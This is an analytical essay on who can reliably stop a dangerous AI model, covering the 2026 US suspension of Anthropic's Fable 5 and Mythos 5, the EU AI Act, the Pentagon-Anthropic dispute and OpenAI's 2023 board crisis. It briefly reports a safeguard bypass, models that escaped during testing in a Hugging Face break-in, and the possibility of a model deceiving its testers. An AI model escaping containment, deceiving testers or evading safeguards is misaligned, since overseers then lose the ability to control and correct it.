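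A harder question is whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Under the export rules, a company exports technology by sending it abroad or by releasing it to a foreign person in the United States, which counts as an export to that person's home country. Someone using Fable 5 sends a prompt to a server and receives an answer, but never receives the weights. Commerce could have argued that any of three things was the export:

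| Possible export | Whom a control would affect | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign staff at Anthropic who work with them | Customers never receive the weights |
| Access to the running model | Every foreign user | The bureau has long treated remote use of software as falling outside export controls |
| The model's answers | Foreign users who receive controlled technical information | Lutnick's letter restricted whole models and did not identify any such information |

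Export law fits the models' weights best, but controlling the weights would have done little about the danger that worried officials. Rozenshtein pointed out that such a control could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw.

The bureau's earlier advice is evidence against treating access as an export. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to give the bureau power over remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the bureau already had that power.

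The government's best reply is probably that a foreign lab could copy much of a model's ability without seeing its weights, by training its own model on huge numbers of the stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* disputes this by comparing models to ordinary software. A programmer can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the rules do not treat giving a foreigner the finished program as a release of the source code. The essay argues that the possibility of distillation likewise shouldn't be enough to make access to a model an export.

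Legion LegalTech, which had built its platform on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, asked a federal judge in Washington on 23 June to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), the company argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under the Export Control Reform Act.

Commerce lifted the controls seven days after Legion sued. Legion no longer needed a judge to restore its access, so the government could argue that there was nothing left to decide. Legion's best answer would be that Commerce had kept the right to reimpose the controls. A judge would have to accept that answer before deciding whether access to a hosted model is an export, so the lawsuit became much less likely to settle that question.

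Anthropic had stronger reasons than Legion not to sue. *The Once and Future Fable* guessed that the company would probably win if a judge considered the merits, but that suing could end any chance of a political settlement. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Open hostility with the administration could have obstructed the sale (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

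### What Anthropic gave to get the models back

Anthropic's engineers met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, and intense daily talks followed. Officials gave different accounts of what would end the suspension. Sacks wrote that the government wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the flaw. Another official had told Axios that Fable 5 should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which Anthropic could not do.

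On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return to more than 100 US companies and government agencies, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported. Foreign employees of these organizations and of Anthropic could use it too. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards but came back first because the government could approve its users one by one. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved users "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.

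Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say that it had retrained the model itself.

Anthropic also promised to give government testers expanded early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. Its staff would work alongside the testers. It would report significant jailbreaks quickly, supply research teams and computing power for joint work, and help develop a voluntary standard for the industry. Some of these promises extended earlier cooperation, so not all of them resulted from the order.

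Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) describes the commitments in Lutnick's final letter more broadly, as detecting and addressing security risks, working with the government on release protocols, and reporting malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. He did not define the circumstances or promise the company notice, a hearing or an appeal.

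### Bargaining before and after the order

The order changed what each side would get if the talks failed, and therefore what terms each could demand. Suppose, for illustration, that running the models is worth 20 to Anthropic, and that a better filter would cost Anthropic 2 and be worth 6 to the government.

Before the order, Anthropic could run the models without a deal. Adding the filter would produce a total gain of 4 for the two sides. If they split that equally, the government would pay Anthropic 4, of which 2 would cover the company's cost and 2 would be its half of the gain.

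After the order, the models stay off unless the two sides reach a deal. Without a deal, Anthropic gets nothing and the government avoids all of the risk, which is worth, say, 8 to it. Bringing the models back with the new filter is worth 18 to Anthropic and 6 to the government. The total of 24 is 16 more than the two sides have without a deal. If they split that gain equally, each is 8 better off, so Anthropic ends up with 8 and the government with 16. To reach that split, Anthropic has to provide the filter and give the government a further 10 in money or favours.

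Anthropic adds the filter in both cases, but under the order it makes a payment instead of receiving one. The actual settlement fits this pattern, since Anthropic provided access, staff time and computing. The episode was therefore a form of hold-up, even though most of the terms concerned safety.

The talks differed from the theory in other ways. The two sides interpreted the same report differently and failed to reach an agreement on the first day. The stop then gave them time to test the models and negotiate without exposing the public to the alleged danger, whereas in the worked example any bargaining came before a stop.

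However, taking the models offline hurt others as well as Anthropic. Cyber defenders lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks, and programmers now face more false alarms.

As in the worked example, Anthropic has less reason to look for flaws if it might face another stop without compensation. Early access reduces this problem because government testers can look for flaws themselves.

### How the government did on the five tests

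The government learned of the bypass from Amazon only about two days after the release. Government testers had already helped to attack Fable 5's safeguards, and officials had let the launch go ahead. Kessler told Congress that the order rested on the department's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". The House members had asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind the order, which would show how much officials knew before they acted.

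Officials had little trouble getting the order carried out because Anthropic controlled public access to both models and chose to obey. The case therefore provides little evidence about how such an order would work against a company that resists, and none about a model whose weights anyone can download. The order was also broad, cutting off approved defenders' access to Mythos 5 even though the reported flaw was in Fable 5's safeguards.

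The administration was clearly willing to act, and did so within a day of Amazon's call, despite having just disclaimed compulsory licensing. Most of the harm fell on others, though the administration also had something to lose if the suspension continued. Rozenshtein thought a prolonged ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry, and Semafor reported that European officials and other allies were frustrated at depending on decisions made in Washington.

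The evidence on whether officials acted with restraint is mixed. They asked Anthropic to act before ordering it to, and they lifted the controls after it changed its safeguards. On the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, which suggests officials were not worried only about Anthropic. But officials reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was in a separate dispute with Anthropic, publicly celebrated the order.

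Lutnick's letter could have come from a cautious government or a vindictive one. Officials' response to a similar flaw in a model from a company they liked would be better evidence of their motive. *The Once and Future Fable* condemns the order but still holds that Anthropic should have withdrawn Fable 5 when asked and argued afterwards, to establish a habit of complying before a more serious emergency. That habit would speed up justified stops, but it would also make it easier for the government to impose unjustified ones.

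The government kept its power after using it. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Those tools still depend on a doubtful reading of the word "export". A company with less to lose than Anthropic might challenge the next order and win, unless Congress first gives the bureau clear authority over remote access.

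## How far can a government be relied on to stop a model?

A government can order a private lab to stop a model, as the Commerce Department did to Anthropic in June 2026, or it can own the lab and stop the model itself. It needs legal grounds to order a private lab to stop, and the company can challenge the order in court. A government that owns the lab doesn't need legal grounds, but it has to give up something it wanted. The US government has faced similar decisions about its own nuclear reactors and a private company's airliner, and it acted late both times.

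### Outside authority or owner

| | Government as outside authority | Government as owner |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for a stop | A statute or contract term that fits the case | The owner's general right to decide |
| Who can object | The company, in court | The project's managers and sponsors, inside government |
| What a stop costs the government | Disrupted services, lost tax and political friction | The project, the money spent on it and any military lead it gave |
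| How it learns of a danger | From the company, inspectors, rivals or victims | From its own managers or contractors |
| Who notices if it does nothing | Often the press, legislators or other regulators | Perhaps nobody, if the project is secret |

In the worked example, government ownership looks ideal. The government would receive all the revenue from a dangerous model and bear all the harm, so it would test thoroughly and stop every model it found to be dangerous. The average loss would be 1.8 per run, without bargaining or compensation.

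But the calculation assumes that the government acts as one person. The managers of a state lab would not bear the harm, and their careers would depend on delivering the model. They would also see the test results before any minister or legislator did. They could therefore share the private lab's reluctance to look for dangers.

A government can also be in a position between regulating a lab and owning it. The Cairo Review predicts that US control will grow in stages, starting with reporting and testing, then permission for some training runs and releases, and then classified projects inside private labs. Officials would seize a company, it predicts, only if those measures failed or a crisis struck. It also notes that in June Trump appeared to propose public stakes in the leading labs. A minority stake would combine weaknesses of both positions, because the government would still need a legal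 ground to order a stop and would lose money on its shares if it gave the order.

A financial rescue could also give a government more control over a lab and more to lose from stopping its models. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard imagines a government whose pressure on a lab scares off investors. The government then has to guarantee the lab's loans and computing contracts to protect the wider economy, and it takes board seats in return.

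### What a government can do that a lab cannot

A dangerous model would mostly harm people who have no contract with the lab. A government answers to those people through elections, while a company's board answers mainly to shareholders. Elections are an imprecise check, since voters judge many issues at once and rarely learn about disasters that officials prevented. But they still give a government a much stronger reason to protect the public than any company has.

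A government can also compel people outside the lab. A board can instruct its own staff, but it can't order a cloud host to cut off a stolen copy or search the premises of someone who refuses to hand one over. If a lab's executives ignored an order to stop, officials could ask a court to enforce it and, where the law allowed, prosecute them.

Above all, a government can stop every lab in its territory at the same time. Suppose each of four American labs would lose $3 billion by pausing for a few weeks. A lab that paused alone would lose a further $20 billion because its customers would move to the other three. If that lab would bear $10 billion of the harm from a disaster, it would not pause alone, even if it were certain the disaster was coming.

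The $20 billion is a loss to the lab but not to the country, since the other labs gain it. If the government orders all four to pause, none of them loses customers to another, and the total cost is $12 billion. A government that counts the full harm from a $1 trillion disaster would give the order if the chance of that disaster were above 1.2%. The labs would also find the order easier to accept, since each would lose $3 billion instead of $23 billion.

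US officials do not yet have an obvious legal basis for ordering all four labs to pause. Commerce's June letter named one company's models, and both stop bills in the House are triggered by a particular incident or a particular model's risk. The Commerce Secretary would probably have to make a separate case against each lab, including those whose tests had found nothing.

### Rivals abroad

A government that stops its own labs has the same problem as a lab that pauses alone, because labs abroad carry on. Suppose that stopping the four American labs removes only half the risk. The chance of disaster needed to justify a stop then doubles to 2.4%. If officials also value the lost lead over other countries at $100 billion, the stop costs $112 billion and prevents at most an expected $500 billion of harm, so they would wait until the chance of disaster was above 22%.

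Whether the US government would stop a model depends more on how much officials value the country's lead over China than on the cost to the labs. *The Cairo Review* criticised Anthropic for merging two claims, that advanced AI needs strong safety rules and that the United States should stay decisively ahead of China. When American leaders describe the technology as more dangerous, Chinese leaders have more reason to see American labs as part of a military project and to speed up their own.

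An agreement between the American and Chinese governments would lower the threshold again, because each could stop its own labs. The Cairo Review reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, suggested an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency that could include China. Beijing could probably carry out its side of an agreement, because Chinese officials have more ways to steer private companies than American ones do, including registration rules, control over computing and informal guidance. However, they also depend on those companies' engineers and worry about driving them away. Each government would also need some way to check that the other had no secret project running.

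A stop can also push risk abroad. Customers who fear that Washington might switch off the model they use have a reason to move to models with published weights, many of them Chinese. American officials could then stop fewer of the models that people depend on.

### A government stops its own reactors

During the Cold War, the US government halted one of its own military projects, which it considered essential. Its Savannah River plant in South Carolina made plutonium and tritium, a form of hydrogen used in nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy owned the reactors and regulated their safety, while the chemical company Du Pont ran them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses commercial reactors, had no authority there. By 1988, three of the plant's five reactors were still in service.

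Officials had plenty of warning about safety problems at the US Department of Energy's reactors. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, the department asked the National Research Council to review the reactors, and in 1987 the department ran them at lower power because of doubts about their emergency cooling. That October, the council's committee reported that the department relied almost entirely on its contractors to identify safety problems, partly because the contractors had more technical skill. The committee recommended independent outside oversight.

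In August 1988 Du Pont's operators tried to restart P, one of the three reactors, and it did not behave as they had calculated. They carried on for several days without stopping to find out why. Safety officials from the department's headquarters objected, and the reactor went offline that month. The other two were already down for maintenance and other work, so the government had no working source of new tritium.

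Congress then made it much harder to restart them. At a hearing on 30 September, Senator John Glenn and Representative Mike Synar released a 1985 Du Pont memo that listed 30 significant reactor incidents going back to 1957. Department officials in Washington said they had not known about many of them. Du Pont maintained that it had reported them to the government's staff at the plant. If both were right, the staff at the plant knew about incidents that had not reached the people with authority to stop the reactors.

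The department had expected to restart the reactors within months, but it spent years on repairs and retraining. The K reactor ran briefly for tests in 1992, but none of the reactors returned to production. Tritium decays by about 5.5% a year, so the stop was a real military disadvantage, although the end of the Cold War soon reduced it by letting the government reuse tritium from retired warheads. The United States did not produce tritium again until 2003, in a commercial reactor.

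Savannah River is therefore evidence that a government can stop a valuable project of its own while a rival is still armed. It is weaker evidence that the government would do so unprompted. The three reactors went offline one at a time, mostly for ordinary reasons, rather than on a single order from an Energy Secretary. The scandal then made it politically harder to restart them.

A state AI project could deliberately use that inertia. If a model had to go offline at fixed intervals for tests, and could return only when a named official signed off on it, officials who were unsure would delay its return.

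Secrecy and dependence on the contractor did the most damage in this case. Congress responded in 1988 by creating the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent body that can investigate the Energy Department's plants and publish recommendations. The Energy Secretary has to answer the recommendations but may reject them, so the department that owns the plants still makes the decision. Both problems would probably be worse in a secret AI project. A reactor accident can leave damaged fuel and radiation readings, but a model's attempt to deceive its testers might leave only a log file that few people could interpret.

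### A regulator waits for the rest of the world

Unlike the Energy Department, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had none of the conflicts of interest that come with ownership, and it had clear legal authority to ground Boeing's 737 MAX. It was still one of the last major regulators to do so.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 29 October 2018 | A Lion Air 737 MAX crashes in Indonesia and kills 189 people |
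| 7 November 2018 | The FAA tells airlines to remind pilots how to respond if faulty sensor data pushes the nose down |
| December 2018 | FAA analysts estimate about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime without a fix |
| 10 March 2019 | An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashes and kills 157 people |
| 11 March 2019 | China grounds the plane; the FAA tells other regulators that it is airworthy |
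| 12 March 2019 | Britain and the European Union ground it; the FAA says it has no basis to do so |
| 13 March 2019 | Canada restricts it, citing satellite data; President Trump announces a US grounding hours later |

The December estimate works out to roughly one crash every three years over the fleet's life of about 45 years. Managers judged they could let the plane fly while Boeing rewrote the flight-control software at fault. The public did not learn of the estimate until a House hearing a year later, so passengers and most foreign regulators had no chance to dispute that judgment.

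After the second crash, some FAA engineers wanted to ground the plane. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2023 that a preliminary calculation had put the chance of another accident within 60 days at about 25%. The engineers had not finished the analysis, and senior officials wanted detailed flight data before acting. Meanwhile, Boeing's chief executive had called Trump to vouch for the plane.

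The FAA said it changed its mind because evidence from the wreckage and better satellite tracking linked the two crashes. That may well be true, since Canada relied on similar data. But regulators in China and Europe had already grounded the plane on suspicion alone, and by 13 March the United States was almost the only large market where it still flew. Waiting could no longer protect Boeing's reputation, and the FAA would have found a third crash very hard to explain.

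The FAA's dependence on Boeing had weakened the agency well before the 737 MAX crashes. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the plane's certification work on its behalf. In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the plane's flight-control software. An AI agency that asked a lab to test its own models and report the results would face the same risk.

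After grounding the 737 MAX, the FAA kept it out of service until November 2020, although Boeing pressed for an earlier return and lost billions of dollars. As at Savannah River, officials found it easier to continue a stop than to begin one.

The comparison with AI is imperfect, because two similar crashes within five months are much stronger evidence than any official is likely to have about a model that has not yet caused a disaster. Foreign regulators could also protect their own passengers by closing their airspace, whereas a country that blocks a dangerous model is still exposed to cyberattacks the model carries out from abroad. Still, the foreign regulators were useful because they had less to lose than the FAA from a decision against an American company. The European Commission is the most obvious candidate for that role with American AI models.

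### What the European Commission can do

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has given the European Commission a power to take general-purpose AI models off the EU market. The Commission acts through its AI Office, and can proceed in steps:

1. It can require a company to hand over documents and information.
2. If those are not enough, or if it suspects a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so.
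3. It can request that the company comply with the Act or reduce a serious risk that the evaluation has found.
4. It can request that the company restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

The Commission may first discuss the problem with the company and can make any commitments the company offers legally binding. If the company ignores a request, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's Court of Justice can review the fine.

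A fine of three per cent of annual revenue equals about 11 days of a company's revenue. For Anthropic, at its third-quarter rate, that would be roughly $2 billion. The Act uses revenue from the previous financial year, so a fast-growing company would pay a smaller share of its current sales. A lab might find the fine cheaper than leaving the European market, although it would also have to consider how national courts and European customers would respond.

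The European Commission can recall a model from Europe, but the company can still train it, run it internally and sell it elsewhere.

The first cases will test whether the Act covers the summer's break-ins. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the requests to leading developers covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. Among other things, the Office asked whether companies run models in environments the models cannot break out of.

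Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the EU AI Act applies to models that escape during testing. The Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model is put on the market. Lawyers have argued that this exclusion puts both companies' tests outside the Commission's authority.

The Commission has two good replies. The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use. The exclusion also does not apply to testing "in real world conditions", and Hugging Face's servers were a real-world setting. A lab could answer that the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and that nobody intended these models to operate outside one.

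The Commission probably has a stronger case for models that were already on sale than for the internal prototype that took part in the Hugging Face break-in, because the exclusion covers only the period before release. Even if the Commission won on the prototype, withdrawing it from the market would achieve nothing, because OpenAI had not released it. To prevent another escape, the Commission would need to change how the lab runs its tests, so its power to require risk reduction matters more here than its power to recall a model.

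Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported on 6 December that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open in December or slip to January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, despite the exemption for such research.

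At that pace, the Commission will open its investigations about five months after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the break-ins. The US government took Fable 5 offline within a day of Amazon's warning. The Commission's procedure protects companies far better against an arbitrary order, but the Commission has not yet shown that it could stop a model in an emergency.

### When the government wants fewer limits

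The arguments for government control depend on officials using it to make models safer. In early 2026, the US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, used its power over Anthropic to try to remove limits on a model. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California describes the attempt in detail.

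American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military users banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons, which kill without human control. In autumn 2025 the defence department demanded that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two, because it believed that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate surveillance by AI.

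On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the company's restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, and cut it off from the government and its contractors. Alternatively, he might compel it to comply under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the government direct industrial production. These threats were inconsistent, since Hegseth would be labeling the company a security risk in one case and treating its model as essential in the other.

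Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, while Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next day, a senior defence official who had written the memo justifying the designation emailed Anthropic's chief executive about their draft contract, saying "we are very close here".

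Hegseth did not carry out the threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court has decided whether the government can use it to make a lab retrain a model. jhallard, who worked on the technical side of a frontier lab, thinks a determined government would find a legal route but might regret it. In jhallard's hypothetical scenario, a lab trains a model to refuse certain military requests, and officials force the lab to train the refusals out. The engineers comply slowly, and senior alignment researchers, who study how to make models act as people intend, are the first to resign. The government would then have a more obedient model and fewer people able to notice problems with it.

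Anthropic had very little power over the copies of Claude that the military was already using. The usage limits were contract terms that the company could not enforce technically. It could not see the military's prompts, or "access, alter, or shut down" a model once the department had it. If Anthropic discovered a dangerous fault in the military's version, it could warn the department, but only the government or its contractors could switch the model off.

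Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because Hegseth had relied on two statutes. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public views and denied it a fair process. By then the government had conceded that Claude posed no greater technical risk than any comparable AI model. Lin struck down the designation made under one of the statutes and blocked both Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

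The federal appeals court in Washington, which heard the challenge to the other designation, deferred more to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the designation. It contrasted the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the danger of judges managing military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, two of the three judges questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

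On 25 September a US appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. A commander could reasonably fear this, but it suggests that an agency that relies on a model may see the ability to stop it as a defect and prefer suppliers who give that ability up.

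On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. Until the court acts, only one of the two designations stands. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company argues that the ruling exposes American businesses to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

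Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a supplier of essential AI cannot keep control over lawful military uses without creating uncertainty in operations. Elected officials, not company executives, answer for wars. This is a good reason for the department to buy from someone else, which Lin agreed it was free to do, but it does not explain why a contractor with no military use for Claude should have to stop buying it.

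The dispute is strong evidence against relying on officials' restraint. Lin's finding of retaliation may be overturned on appeal, but there is no doubt that officials wanted a model with fewer limits and used powers meant for other purposes to punish a company that refused. Other labs could see what happened to it. An official with a broad power to stop models could press the same demand harder by threatening to stop a safe model unless its developer loosened its limits.

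### When the officials change

How a government uses the Defense Production Act also depends heavily on who holds office. In October 2023, President Biden issued an order under the Act requiring developers of powerful models to share their safety-test results with the government. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Thirteen months later, Hegseth threatened to use the same Act to remove a model's restrictions.

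Officials who promise to stop dangerous models, or to compensate labs that report them, may later have reason to break that promise, a problem known as time inconsistency. Changes of administration make the promise even less reliable, because different people may have to keep it. If each new administration had a 70% chance of continuing a pause it inherited, the pause would have only about a one in three chance of surviving three changes of administration (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34). Congress could improve the odds by writing the pause into a statute, which a new President could not revoke alone.

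Turnover can also help, since voters can remove officials who refuse to act, and new officials have less need to defend old decisions. The Savannah River reactors went offline in the last months of the Reagan administration. James Watkins, who became Energy Secretary in March 1989, had not vouched for the plant's safety. He kept the reactors off while his department inspected its facilities and publicly admitted how badly it had run them.

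## Would a private board stop its own company's model?

The board of a private lab can stop a model without a statute or an export rule, because the company owns the weights and the board runs the company. Directors can also act on evidence that would never satisfy a court. But stopping a model would cost their company revenue. They also depend on its executives and engineers to tell them about a danger and to carry out the order.

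### What directors can order

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under the law of Delaware. The Delaware Code's *Duties of directors* (2024) gives the board of such a company the task of managing or directing its business. Directors act by vote, so on Anthropic's seven-member board four of them would normally be enough to stop a model. A board can:

- instruct executives to halt training, refuse a release or withdraw a model already on sale
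- reserve future release decisions for itself or for one of its committees
- demand test results and hire outside experts to check them
- dismiss a chief executive who disobeys, and appoint one who will comply

*Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) describes how Anthropic divides release decisions between its executives and its board. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's safety policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether the resulting plans can go ahead. A board committee helps oversee safety.

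Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve any risk report that relies heavily on the argument that the company's models add relatively little to the risks other companies' models create anyway. This veto is well placed, since a lab could use that argument to excuse almost any release. But executives who justify a release on other grounds may not need a vote. To stop such a release, the directors would have to intervene on their own initiative and overrule the chief executive.

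### Permission without obligation

According to McDonnell and Rozenshtein's *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (2024), directors of an ordinary Delaware company are supposed to favour profit when they must choose between it and safety. Courts still give directors a lot of leeway, and directors could usually defend stopping a model by arguing that a disaster would ruin the shareholders too.

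Directors of a public benefit corporation have to balance the stockholders' financial interests against the company's stated public benefit and the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects. The law protects them if their decision is informed and disinterested, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it.

If Anthropic's directors studied worrying test results, listened to the sales team's objections and then withdrew a model that earned $50 million a day, a stockholder who sued them would probably lose.

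A judge applied this protection for the first time on 29 July 2026. The directors of MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation, had approved a deal that would let investors raise their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other stockholders complained that the directors had not properly checked the market for better terms. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, by Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, explains why the judge dismissed the claims. The directors did not have to get the best value for stockholders, and their decision would have failed the "sound judgment" test only if it amounted to wasting the company's assets. The law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) wrote that, under the ruling, directors "can and must balance" the three interests. The case was about selling control of a company, but the same reasoning should protect directors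 who stop a model.

The same legal protection should cover directors who leave the model running, because their decision is just as informed if they read the same test results and decide that the benefits outweigh the danger. The statute gives the public no right to sue directors for getting the balance wrong, although victims could still sue the company on other grounds. Only larger stockholders can enforce the balancing duty. According to Akin Gump's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*, they need 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million. The $2 million threshold is about 24,100 shares at Anthropic's offering price of $83.

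McDonnell and Rozenshtein concluded that public benefit corporation status does little by itself, because a company can cite the public interest as a pretext while pursuing profit. But directors of such a company cannot plausibly say that the law forced them to keep selling a dangerous model.

### OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive

In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its strongest power, firing the chief executive, but he returned within days. A nonprofit with a six-member board then controlled OpenAI. Three members worked for the company: chief executive Sam Altman, board chair Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, were independent directors who held no shares in it.

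On Friday 17 November, OpenAI (2023) announced that the board had dismissed Altman because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The announcement contained no examples. The board also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company.

Over the weekend Altman returned to the office for talks, but the directors rejected him and appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video service Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft, which had pledged up to $13 billion to OpenAI, offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to join them.

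By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, signed too. Investors were considering legal action, and Fortune (2023) reported that a venture capital firm had helped draft the letter. On Tuesday a Microsoft executive promised to match the employees' pay, according to The Hill's *Microsoft offering to match compensation for OpenAI employees threatening to resign*.

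OpenAI decided to rehire Altman four days after dismissing him. Altman and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, later told staff that the new board would consist of Taylor, D'Angelo and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats. Microsoft gained a non-voting seat, which it later gave up.

The board clearly had the formal authority to remove Altman. According to OpenAI's published summary, the law firm WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents and found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion". The firm also found that Altman's conduct had not required his removal, and that the directors had not expected to destabilise the company.

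Real authority lay with the staff and Microsoft. OpenAI's directors could deny the staff access to the company's weights and computers, and in Hart and Moore's theory an owner's power comes from this kind of control. But Microsoft had its own computers and a licence to OpenAI's technology, so the staff could expect to rebuild much of what they left behind and had little to fear from the directors.

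The staff also had money at stake, because they were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Some investors pulled out after Altman's dismissal, and others took their place once he was back, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by TipRanks. Having no shares of their own did not help the independent directors prevail against several hundred employees with shares to protect.

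### How much this says about a stop

WilmerHale found that the board acted because it no longer trusted Altman, not out of concern about product safety, security or the pace of development. The directors never asked anyone to stop a model, so the crisis is indirect evidence about what would happen if they did.

Stopping a model might have gone better for OpenAI's directors in some ways than firing Sam Altman did in 2023. A popular chief executive would have kept his job, and the directors could have shown the staff test results, whereas they explained very little about the firing. They would also have needed only a few engineers to switch the model off. Even the firing took effect at once and lasted four days, which could be long enough for experts to examine a dangerous model.

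A long pause would be harder to sustain. It costs money every day, and the staff can threaten to leave at any point. A chief executive who opposed the pause could lead the same kind of revolt. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), the staff's letter alleged that the directors had said letting OpenAI be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. If the directors did say this, they were taking the mission literally, yet nearly all of their employees wanted them to leave.

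Fear of a walkout could make directors accept a much higher risk of disaster before stopping a model. The company in the earlier example has $10 billion to lose from a disaster and stops a model when the chance of one is above 33%. If its directors also see a one-in-ten chance that the staff will leave over the stop, at a cost of $50 billion, the expected cost of stopping rises from $3.3 billion to $8.3 billion and the threshold rises to 83%.

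Testimony in Elon Musk's 2026 lawsuit trial against Altman and OpenAI suggested that the directors had also lacked reliable information. McCauley said in a recorded deposition that they had seriously doubted whether they could believe what Altman told them (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence about Altman's honesty for the directors (RTÉ). A board that needs a year to learn whether it can believe its chief executive would struggle to judge an urgent warning about a model.

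Musk's lawyers also alleged that Altman had released the model GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and their paid expert witness, said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He was assuming that the allegation was true. If it was, the directors had no chance to refuse the release.

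### When labs have held models back

Labs have sometimes restricted their own models. OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2, an early language model, because it did not know what effect easily generated text would have. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, noted that GPT-2 proved harmless, though he thought the concern had been reasonable. By his count, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the next model that a developer initially withheld from the public entirely.

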